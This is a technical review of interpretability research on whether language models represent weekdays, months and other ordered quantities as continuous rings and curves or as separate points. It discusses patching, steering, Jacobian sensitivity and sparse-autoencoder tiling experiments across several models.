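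In a second version of the experiment, Engels and colleagues took the weekday plane from their clusters of SAE directions at layer 8 of Mistral and fitted only the circle within it to these prompts. The new answer's logit then exceeded the original's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the usual method. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the SAE circle still gave a lead of 2.32, while the usual one had practically no effect. A plane found by clustering SAE directions, without weekday labels, therefore controls the answers to arithmetic questions.

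Engels and colleagues found that patching only the plane containing the ring had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation, which suggests that later layers get most of their information about the day from this plane. If the weekdays formed a simplex and the logits responded in proportion to each day's direction, the patch would have only about a third of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

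The result doesn't show what later layers do with that information. The patch would have the same effect whether those layers performed a rotation or looked up the answer in a memorised table of 49 entries, such as "Monday and two gives Wednesday".

To test this, Engels and colleagues moved the point to 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre in layer 5 of Mistral and recorded the top answer at each position. The answer depended mainly on the angle, so the plane divided into wedges. They conclude that Mistral uses the circle as a two-dimensional representation whose angle encodes the day. But seven separate detectors, each responding to one direction in the plane, would also produce wedges, because the detector whose direction is nearest to the point's would always respond most strongly.

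### Noise in the fitted subspace

Tiblias and colleagues disturbed the date instead of replacing it with a chosen one. For a map $W$ that SMDS had fitted, they changed the activation at the last token of the date to

$$x' = x + W^{-1}\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $m$ dimensions of the fitted shape. They added the noise at the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the three tasks it answered best, which concern dates, seasons and parts of the day. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even with $m = 2$. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least about 100 dimensions.

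This contrast is less striking than it sounds, because random directions in a large space hardly overlap with any particular plane. The activations have 3,072 dimensions, so with equal variance in each direction, noise in a random 100-dimensional subspace would put only about 3% as much variance into the date plane as noise aimed directly at it. The two kinds of noise also need to be the same size in activation space, which isn't automatic, because $W^{-1}$ converts distances on a small ideal shape into distances between activations. A harder control would use directions along which activations at the same token vary as much as they do in the date plane, but which don't distinguish the dates.

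Even with that control, the experiment would provide little evidence about shape, because noise could lower accuracy whether the values form a ring or a simplex. The same is true of erasing directions in the arithmetic study by Kumar and colleagues. Circular patching is more informative because it predicts a specific new answer.

The noise did disrupt the arrangement of dates at the last token of the prompt, although a rough version of the shape survived. Noise in later layers did less harm than noise in the first layer. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that by then the information has spread to other tokens, and the model can rebuild it from those. Clock times were the least sensitive to noise, probably because the noise hits only the token for the minutes, and the hour is usually enough to answer the question.

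### Do models with cleaner shapes answer better?

Tiblias and colleagues also compared SMDS scores with accuracy. Across the three instruction-tuned Llama models, better fits were associated with higher accuracy (Spearman's rank correlation 0.513, $p$ = 0.017). Across the three small models in their main analysis, one each from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, there was almost no correlation (−0.034).

They explain the difference by noting that only the Llama models answered above chance. In their view, most models arrange their knowledge well, but some fail to use it. This is plausible, and GPT-2's weekdays are a similar case. However, the positive correlation then comes from a group of models chosen partly for their accuracy.

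Differences between tasks could also produce the correlation. The published $p$-value matches a sample of 21, which would be three models on seven tasks. Almost any shape fits the two tasks with only four labels, so they score above 6, while most other tasks score between 1 and 4. Both are also among the three tasks that Llama-3.2-3B answered best. Easy questions with few labels would create a positive correlation even if a cleaner shape never helped any model. Comparing many models on the same task would avoid this problem.

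### The same dates under different questions

In the SMDS study, Tiblias and colleagues claim that models reshape a concept to suit the question. Their prompts for dates, seasons and temperature differ only in the question at the end. When the question is who did something first, SMDS finds a circle at the last token. When the question is who did it in a given season, SMDS finds four clusters, and for a warm or cold month it finds two. They suggest that the model is in effect switching between regression and classification.

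The labels changed with each question, though, from 365 dates to four seasons to two temperature classes. The cluster rule could not have won with 365 dates, so part of the change from a circle to clusters comes from the analysis.

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. A typical ending is "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is". The label for this prompt is "fall", and that word comes immediately before the token where SMDS tests for the shape. A model that carried the word forward by one token would produce four tight clusters without using any of the dates. This would also explain the very good fit.

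The circle at the last token has a similar weakness. Because the three dates in the sample prompts are close together, a rough average of them would fall near the correct date on the circle. So the circle could appear before the model has chosen an answer, or even if it never chooses correctly.

Researchers could fit each set of labels to the activations from every question, to see whether the activations themselves change. They could also delete the three statements and keep only the question. If the seasonal clusters remained, the question's wording would have produced them.

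### Answering by ordinary addition

Small networks trained only on modular addition do compute with their circles, through identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b$$

which amounts to rotating one number's point by the other number's angle. A natural guess is that language models answer calendar questions in the same way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does something else. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in any sum, and then converts 14 into February.

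They tested questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about the clock. Most of its errors were on questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Rotation would not explain this, because December is an ordinary point on a ring. If the model adds first, those questions need an extra step.

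To locate the computation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the directions carrying one particular quantity. Consider the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If we could transfer only the month from the first prompt to the second, the answer to the second should change from June to December. The method swaps part of the activation,

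$$h = h_o + R\left(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\right)$$

where $h_o$ is the activation in the prompt being changed and $h_c$ the one in the other prompt. It adjusts the small set of directions in $R$ until the swap gives the intended answer on as many pairs as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. Feucht and colleagues searched separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer, using up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for clock times and sums.

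At the last token, the feed-forward block of layer 18 was the decisive step in all four tasks. Just before this block, swapping the starting value or the offset worked more than 95% of the time on the calendar and clock questions. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The block therefore combines the two inputs into something that determines the answer.

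Feucht and colleagues then tested whether the information they transferred represents a month or a number. When they transferred it from the sum "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer February. These transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

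In the other direction, transferring the activation from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to make the model output 14. Across the month questions, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, including those where it mistakenly answered 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers. Both would be at the same point on a twelve-month circle, so at this stage the model still represents the original sum and has not yet converted it to a month.

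When the model wrongly answered a question such as "What month is twenty months after October?", the transfer still recovered the right sum (here 10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of interventions. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

### Circles of ten

The addition involves circles, but their periods don't match the calendar's. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ and $\cos(2\pi n/T)$, where $n$ is the sum, and found reliable signals for periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix uses several of the same periods. The numbers 14 and 2 fall at the same point on a twelve-month circle but at different points on the circles with periods 5 and 10.

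These probes could also be used to steer the model's answers to questions outside their training data. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, which corresponds to July. When Feucht and colleagues set the number circles to the angles for 6, the output shifted from July towards June. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get this effect, so they suggest that changing these directions alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

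Most of the block's contribution to the answer comes from just 28 of its neurons, about 0.2%. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero lowered it only to 86%. A neuron in this model takes two linear readings of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The product scales a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream. The multiplication lets the neuron combine two inputs. On clock questions, for example, one neuron's first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five.

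The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the vectors in each group add up to an arrow pointing at the correct angle on that period's circle. For 18:00 plus four hours, the arrows point to 22 on each circle, which is position 2 on the circle of ten and position 0 on the circle of two. The same neurons respond in the same way to months, days and hours.

### How both results can be true

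Feucht and colleagues also found the calendar ring, which was present throughout the model at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, a ring for the answer did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a faint ring, but their finding that the model treats 3 and 15 separately doesn't depend on that search.

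Circular patching changes the token for the starting day or month in early layers, while the addition happens at the last token in the middle layers. Moving August's point on the ring to October changes the number that later enters the sum from 8 to 10, and the answer changes accordingly. The ring can therefore carry the input even if the model doesn't use it to do the addition.

If the conversion from ring to number uses only the ring's plane, it can't be purely linear. A linear map of a flat ring produces only waves that repeat once a year, but the number circles require waves that repeat every two, five or ten months. Engels and colleagues' patch worked on Llama 3 8B, a close predecessor of the model in the addition study, even though it replaced everything outside the plane with its average. If both models add in the same way, some nonlinear step between the month's token and layer 18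 must convert a position on the ring into a number.

The model may still use the calendar ring in the final step, when it converts 14 to February. The cycle of twelve matters in this step, but Feucht and colleagues didn't trace how the model does it. They also studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. A question such as how many months lie between July and September might depend on the ring more directly, because the answer is a distance between two points on it.

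### Steering along a curve

A common way to steer a model is to push its activation in a straight line from one value of a concept to another. If the values lie on a curve, the straight line leaves the region where activations normally occur. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering along the curve gives more natural outputs.

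The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters ("What is four letters after m?") and ages. They reduced the activations at layer 28 to 64 principal components, averaged them for each possible answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model gave the possible answers. For weekdays, this second curve is a loop, because when the model gives Friday the highest probability, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

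To steer from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or the straight line. Along the curve, probability shifted from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

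The table compares curved and straight paths on three measures. The first two columns list the curved path's value before the straight path's. The first column gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second gives the cumulative departure of the steered outputs from the output curve, so lower is better. For the third, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve, searched numerically for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely these followed the activation curve ($R^2$), with the straight line's value for comparison.

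| Task | Correlation of distances | Departure from normal outputs | Match to the activation curve: found path, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.34, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89, 0.53 | 0.36, 1.09 | 0.75, 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999, 0.71 | 2.42, 6.95 | 0.78, 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999, 0.36 | 5.21, 13.49 | 0.47, 0.24 |

Curved steering clearly works better on these tasks, but much of the agreement between the two curves comes from how they were fitted. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted both curves through the same values in the same order, so the distance along either one grows by roughly one step per value. Two sequences of random, evenly spaced points would also give nearly perfect correlations. The orderly transitions are unsurprising too, because the curve passes through the centroid of every intermediate answer, and those centroids would produce the right days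 in order even if they formed a simplex.

The backward search is more independent evidence because it doesn't force the activations to follow the fitted curve. But it restricts them to the 32 principal components along which normal activations vary most, and its match for ages is modest.

The jumps along the straight line are also evidence about the shape. On a flat ring of radius 1, the point halfway between Tuesday and Friday is 0.81 from Wednesday and Thursday but 0.97 from Tuesday and Friday. If the remaining layers used only the angle, even a straight path would pass through Wednesday and Thursday in order. On a simplex, the halfway point is nearest to Tuesday and Friday, and the output would jump from one to the other. The answers at layer 28 therefore seem to have considerable structure outside a single flat ring. This makes sense so close to the output, where the model must assign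 a separate score to each day.

The choice of layer also limits what the experiment can show about computation. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model has combined its inputs by the end of layer 18, so the curve at layer 28 arranges answers the model has already computed. *Spokes, not a Ring* reports that steering at layer 2 gives a more step-like response.

The advantage of steering along a curve instead of a straight line depends on how sharply the curve bends. *Curveball Steering* (2026) generated artificial activations on curved surfaces in 512 dimensions and found that the advantage of nonlinear steering increased with the curvature. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers models between personas, suggests comparing the length of the curved path with the straight-line distance. When the two are nearly equal, the paths almost coincide and straight-line steering is enough.

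### A curve inside a working mechanism

The character-counting curve from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* is the best example of a shape that a model uses in a computation. In that study, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in text of a fixed width. To do this, it needs the line width, the number of characters already in the current line and the length of the next word. If earlier lines are 60 characters long and the current one has 55, a nine-letter word belongs on the next line.

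Both the width and the count lie on curves. Some attention heads compare them by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one of them could.

The model then represents the remaining space on the line and the length of the next word in two nearly perpendicular subspaces. In the combined space, a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a linear readout is enough to decide whether to break the line.

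A rotation can shift every count by about the same number of characters only because neighbouring counts are next to each other on the curve. If each count had an unrelated direction, a head could still match counts to widths, but it would need a separate pairing for every value and far more than the curve's six dimensions.

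## Is the weekday circle a continuous ring or seven separate points?

Unlike the character-counting curve, the weekday ring runs through only seven averages, and the rest of it is interpolation.

For the weekday circle to be a continuous ring, some real inputs, such as "late on Monday night", would have to produce activations between the points for Monday and Tuesday. Moving an activation slightly from Monday towards Tuesday would also have to change the later computation slightly.

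### Signs of continuity

Engels and colleagues looked for activations between the weekdays by adding a time of day to each weekday name. They ran phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" through Mistral 7B and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the plain weekday names. "Very early" moved each day towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that Mistral can put intermediate values at the expected places on the circle.

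When Wurgaft and colleagues steered between days, probability moved gradually from each day to the next, which seems to meet the second condition. But they steered at layer 28 of 32, where the logits respond almost in proportion to the activation because the layer is so close to the output. A point halfway between two centroids then gives roughly the average of their logits, whether the centroids belong to Monday and Tuesday or to cats and dogs. The outputs also form seven clusters in a rough circle, according to *Manifold steering*, a shorter account of the study by the interpretability company Goodfire.

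### Steering around a fitted curve

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested both conditions in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They averaged each day's activations over sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and checked that the shortest closed route through the seven resulting centroids visits the days in calendar order. They joined the centroids with a periodic cubic spline. Between neighbouring days, each coordinate of this curve is a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join smoothly, including where Sunday meets Monday. Each point $\sigma(u)$ on the curve lies in the full residual stream, with $u$ running from 0 to 1 around the loop.

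To steer a sentence about day $s$, they replace the activation $a$ at the weekday token with

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid for that day. This moves the sentence to position $u$ but keeps whatever else distinguishes it from the average sentence about day $s$. They can also leave the ring by using the target

$$\mu + r\,(\sigma(u) - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the seven centroids. Setting $r$ to 0 gives the centre, 1 gives the ring, and larger values lie outside it.

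They steered at layer 2, before most of the computation, and measured the response at the full stop that ends the sentence. They avoided arithmetic questions in the main experiment because a question whose answer must be a weekday could create steps in the response by itself. Weekday names get 74% of the probability after such a question but only 2% after the ordinary sentences.

In Llama-3.1-8B, equal movements around the ring changed the response much less near each day than between days. Steering at layer 28 instead made the response smoother.

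Steps in the output probabilities alone wouldn't rule out a continuous ring, because the conversion from logits to probabilities can create them. Suppose a position on a continuous ring gave each day a logit of $20\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the position and that day. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, Monday would still have 98% of the probability, and three quarters of the way, Tuesday would have 98%.

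But Gupta and colleagues found the same unevenness in the residual stream, before that conversion, and it grew from layer 3 to layer 31. So the layers in between must create at least part of the unevenness.

### Sensitivity in every direction

Their second measurement uses the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each coordinate of the late activation changes with each coordinate of the early one:

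$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}$$

Here $x$ is the steered activation at layer 2 and $h$ is the activation at the full stop in layer 28 (layer 42 in GPT-2 XL). The Frobenius norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is proportional to how much $h$ typically changes when $x$ is pushed very slightly in a random direction. They computed this norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. In Llama, the map has seven regions of low sensitivity, one centred on each day. These regions extend inwards and outwards from the ring, like the spokes in the paper's title.

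The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, measured on the ring itself.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the centroids' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

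The first row shows that intermediate positions clearly do not have intermediate effects in Llama and Mistral. The last row is evidence about whether the positions between days look like normal activations. In Llama the difference is only 12%, much smaller than seven spokes on a coloured map suggest, and in GPT-2 XL there is practically no difference.

The interpretation of the last row relies on earlier work about activation plateaus. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe how, as one input's activation is gradually replaced with another's, later layers may barely respond for most of the way and then change suddenly somewhere in the middle. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that untrained models lack such stable regions and that the boundaries sharpen as training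 progresses or models get larger. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that synthetic activations built from SAE directions lack the plateaus found around real ones.

Low sensitivity is therefore some evidence that an activation resembles those the model normally produces. Gupta and colleagues concede that this evidence is imperfect, because researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations.

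Plateaus also make the staircase harder to interpret. If the path between two unrelated prompts often has a sudden change in the middle, a similar change between Monday and Tuesday may be weak evidence about weekdays in particular. The same change could appear between 14 and 15 degrees Celsius, even though temperature is continuous.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether plateaus are a form of error correction. This idea suggests a way to tell a continuous ring from seven separate points. If later layers cancel small deviations from normal activations, they could cancel movement off a continuous concept's curve but would have to preserve movement along it, since that changes the concept's value. Sensitivity along the curve should then be fairly even. Along the weekday ring it varies by a factor of 3.7 in Llama and 6.7 in Mistral, which favours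 seven separate states.

This argument assumes that the spline follows the path that real intermediate activations would take. If "late Monday" lay well away from the spline, the tested positions would be abnormal even if the concept were continuous. Gupta and colleagues accept that the high sensitivity between days could be specific to their spline, but they argue that this would be a reason not to trust fitted curves.

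### Weekday names and the choice of token

The seven separate names of the days could also produce steps. Steering around the ring greatly changes the logits of weekday names, even where those names are very unlikely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues excluded the seven names from the output, with and without a leading space (14 tokens), the overall response became much smaller but still had seven peaks. Random sets of other tokens also showed the pattern, so the names explain only part of it.

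They repeated the experiment on the arithmetic questions from Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday in the question at layer 2 again produced a stepped response, with the response along the ring 3.56 times as strong between days as at the days themselves. Steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth response. They attribute the difference to the number of layers between the steering and the output.

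Layers 2 and 28 differ in more than depth, since at layer 2 the weekday's token holds the starting day, and at layer 28 the answer position holds the result. Feucht and colleagues found that the addition connecting the two happens at layer 18, which fits the steering results. Steering the weekday's token works about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22, while steering the answer position has no effect until layer 18. Steering the same token at each layer from 2 to 14 would give a cleaner comparison and show whether the steps become more gradual.

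### Where "late on Monday" goes

The tests of time, uncertainty and web text all used Llama-3.1-8B. For the time test, Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." with 22 different hours and read the activation at the weekday.

Early hours moved a day towards the one before and late hours towards the one after, as Engels and colleagues also found. But no hour moved a day by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a continuous clock with noon at each day's centroid, midnight would lie 22 to 30 degrees away. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

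Llama represents the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The first principal component of these activations varies mainly with the hour, and the second and third contain the ring. The plane contains only 0.2% of the variance among the averages for different hours.

To test whether the small shifts matter, Gupta and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They computed the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. They then moved the weekday's activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day.

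| Intervention, all of equal length | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring | less than 0.02 hours |
| Random direction | less than 0.03 hours |
| From late to early, off the ring | 1.8 hours earlier |
| From early to late, off the ring | 1.1 hours later |

Moving an activation halfway along the ring to the next day changes the predicted time by about a minute, no more than a random movement does. Moving it in a direction off the ring has a much larger effect, so the test can detect a representation of time. This direction is the difference between activations for late and early times, with the part that runs along the ring removed.

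This is good evidence that Llama doesn't use the ring as a clock. It's less direct evidence about Mistral, where Engels and colleagues found the shifts, because nobody steered the hour in that model.

### Torn between two days

The arcs could instead represent uncertainty. If a flight might leave on Monday or Tuesday, the activation might lie between those for the two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the pair of days, the order of the names and the balance between them, then recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28.

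As the balance between the two days became more even, the points moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The points stayed near the direction of one of the two named days, with about the same small angular offset as before, whereas a plain average of Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday. When the sentence favoured the other day, most points lay near that day's direction and moved outwards again. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart.

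For neighbouring days, the two groups of points overlap too much to separate. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the most natural interpretation of the arc between Monday and Tuesday is uncertainty between the two days.

The full stop may also be a poor place to measure how the model represents the day. In web text, the ring at positions after the weekday is roughly a tenth of its size at the weekday itself. The points in the uncertainty sentences are much further from the centre than that, so some information about the day is present at the full stop, but it would be useful to repeat the test at the second weekday's token.

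### Weekdays in ordinary text

Researchers can search natural text without first guessing what the arcs might represent. Gupta and colleagues took 16-token excerpts, each ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the other 32,799 onto it.

At first sight, the arcs between neighbouring weekdays appear to be filled with activations. Activations for the same weekday are typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, and the averages for neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart, so many activations are probably closer to the wrong day's average.

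Most of this scatter doesn't depend on which day the text mentions. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays, giving seven activations per context. Changing the context mostly moved all seven together without changing their arrangement. After they subtracted each context's average from its seven activations, the typical scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the points formed seven separate clusters. Shifts shared by all seven days had accounted for about 87% of the scatter, measured by squared distance.

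So a point plotted between Monday and Tuesday may come from a sentence that is plainly about Monday but whose whole ring has moved. An analyst who plotted ordinary text without the replacements could easily mistake such points for a continuous ring.

However, the web search for excerpts will miss many of the places where people combine a day with a time, because a token's activation can't reflect the text after it. English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night" or "Monday at nine", and the activation at "Monday" can't include the time there. The clock experiment avoids this problem by putting the hour first.

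### Quantities that have values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Others have steered models through interpolated colours and temperatures, as in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, but a quantity the experimenter can set to any value makes a clearer contrast with weekdays.

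Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, such as "533,460,689,432". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that curve. Its activation at each comma must therefore contain an estimate of the curve's mean and spread. Both can take any value, and the experimenter can write a prompt for any of those values.

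They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The activations formed a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. They saw similar curves in other models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families.

This meets the first condition much better than the weekdays do, because a list with a mean of 475 is as ordinary an input as one with a mean of 450 or 500. It would still be worth running such lists to check that they land on the curve between their neighbours. The random variation within the existing lists doesn't provide that check, because the average of 100 numbers typically differs from the true mean by only about 10, which leaves most of each 50-point gap empty.

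Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. When they steered along a straight line, the predicted mean reached 500 but the spread became much too large. The spread stayed close to 100 when they followed a spline through the centroids instead.

The failure of the straight line is more informative than it first appears. They steered in the last layer, where the logits depend on the activation almost linearly (a final rescaling aside). If the logits for each number $n$ followed the bell curves exactly, the average of the two sets would be

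$$-\frac12\left[\frac{(n-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(n-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{200^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The last term is the same for every $n$, so this is a bell curve with mean 500 and the original spread $\sigma$. A straight line would then have worked perfectly. The extra spread suggests that the model's logits depart from the ideal, probably in the tails, where numbers are so unlikely that errors barely affect the training loss. If so, part of the curve's bend comes from these errors.

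Steering in the last layer shares a weakness with the smooth weekday results, because no later computation could turn a gradual change into steps. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that earlier layers treat the mean as continuous. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes could identify which of the nine means a list had with 87% accuracy even at layer 0, so the Jacobian test could be run on this model from an early layer. Finding about the same sensitivity along the curve at 475 as at 450 and 500 would provide the evidence of continuity that is missing for the weekday ring.

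The model's activations don't necessarily follow the curve when it changes its own estimate. Sarfati and colleagues abruptly switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The activations left the curve for a spread of 100, passed through a region of high uncertainty and returned to the curve at the other end. Activations for uncertain weekday sentences also leave their ring instead of moving around it.

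Interpolation can fail even when the quantities themselves are continuous. Sarfati and colleagues used their two curves to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and spread. They started from the centroid for a mean of 500 and a spread of 100, then added the displacements for the new mean and the new spread. The predicted points didn't match the centroids of real lists with those values, possibly because mean and spread interact.

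## How common are these shapes, and can they be found without naming them first?

Researchers mostly study weekdays, dates, durations and temperatures because these concepts have an order that could appear as a curve. Such studies can establish that language models contain these shapes, but not what share of a model's features have one. A model presumably also represents features with no obvious order, such as whether a text is in French or whether a quotation mark is still open, and researchers would have little reason to look for a circle in those. Engels and colleagues searched through SAE directions without starting from a list of concepts, but they were still looking for ring-like patterns, and they found only a few.

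### Nine concepts with an order

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models. They varied nine concepts and recorded activations at the last token in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Concept | Prompts | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, given as a hex code | about 900 | Bowl (paraboloid) |
| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 150 | Line |
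| Age | 99 | Line |
| Country, given coordinates | about 4,000 | Tree |
| Weekday, with a time | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Formality | 1,000 | Line |
| Sentence length | 5,000 | Line |
| Political bias | varies | One continuous dimension |

All nine concepts on the list have an obvious order or hierarchy, so the list can't show that these shapes are "ubiquitous" among other kinds of concepts. At least four of the nine are lines, and a straight line is a single direction with varying intensity. The lines look curved in PCA plots, but this may only be the horseshoe effect.

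To test whether these arrangements affect the output, Bhalla and colleagues divided each range into 5 to 10 bins and computed a centroid for each bin. They then moved one prompt's activation from centroid to centroid in small steps. For temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly, as did those of colour names when the hue changed. As with the weekday curve, a path through every centroid would give roughly this order even if the centroids formed a simplex. But temperature has intermediate values, unlike the weekdays, and more than ten of the model's layers come after layer 19.

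Not every ordered concept gives a clear curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, table rows and the size of numbers in three models. Linear probes were accurate on every task, but the representations of number size needed four to five principal components and showed no clear order when plotted.

### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

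An SAE's dictionary seems a natural place to count features, since nobody has to name them first. But an SAE tends to spread many directions around a circle, as Engels and colleagues found, so no single entry looks like one. Suppose the activations for dates lie on a circle of radius 1:

1. The SAE places $n$ directions at equal angles around the circle.
2. It computes each direction's activity as $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. If $b$ is negative, the activity is above zero only for points close to that direction, which form an arc.
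3. Neighbouring arcs overlap, so two directions are active for most dates, and their weighted sum gives a point between them.
4. As the date advances, one direction's activity fades while the next one's grows.

Training penalises total activity, which favours a fine division. If neighbouring directions are an angle $\Delta$ apart, reproducing a point at angle $\varphi$ past one of them takes a total activity of at least

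$$\frac{\cos(\varphi - \Delta/2)}{\cos(\Delta/2)}$$

This is 1 when the point lies on a direction and highest halfway between two. The average around the circle is $\tan(\Delta/2)/(\Delta/2)$.

| Directions | Arc on which each is active | Average total activity | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.27 | 0 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 0.97 |

A trained SAE only approximates these ideal values. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 directions on a circle and found this pattern, which they call tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of directions.

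With 24 directions, each one is active for about a month of the year. An analyst who looked at just one would see a detector for a period such as late March, and could reasonably record it as an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

Tiling could also keep an SAE from learning other features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features, because it used most of its directions to tile the manifold more finely. This happens when the loss on a manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of directions tiling it, and $\beta$ is smaller than the exponent $\alpha$ in the frequencies of features, where the $i$th most common feature has frequency $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

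The paper leaves open whether real SAEs behave this way. In two SAEs for Google's Gemma models, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which the paper says suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But its formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the SAEs would keep finding new features.

Their strongest argument against heavy tiling is that real features vary in intensity. When they varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle. This happens because the threshold in step 2 is fixed. With eight directions, each should respond to points within 45 degrees of it, which requires a threshold of 0.71 at radius 1. With that threshold, it would respond within 69 degrees at radius 2 and never respond at radius 0.5. Only a threshold of zero gives the same arc at every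 intensity, and that arc is half the circle.

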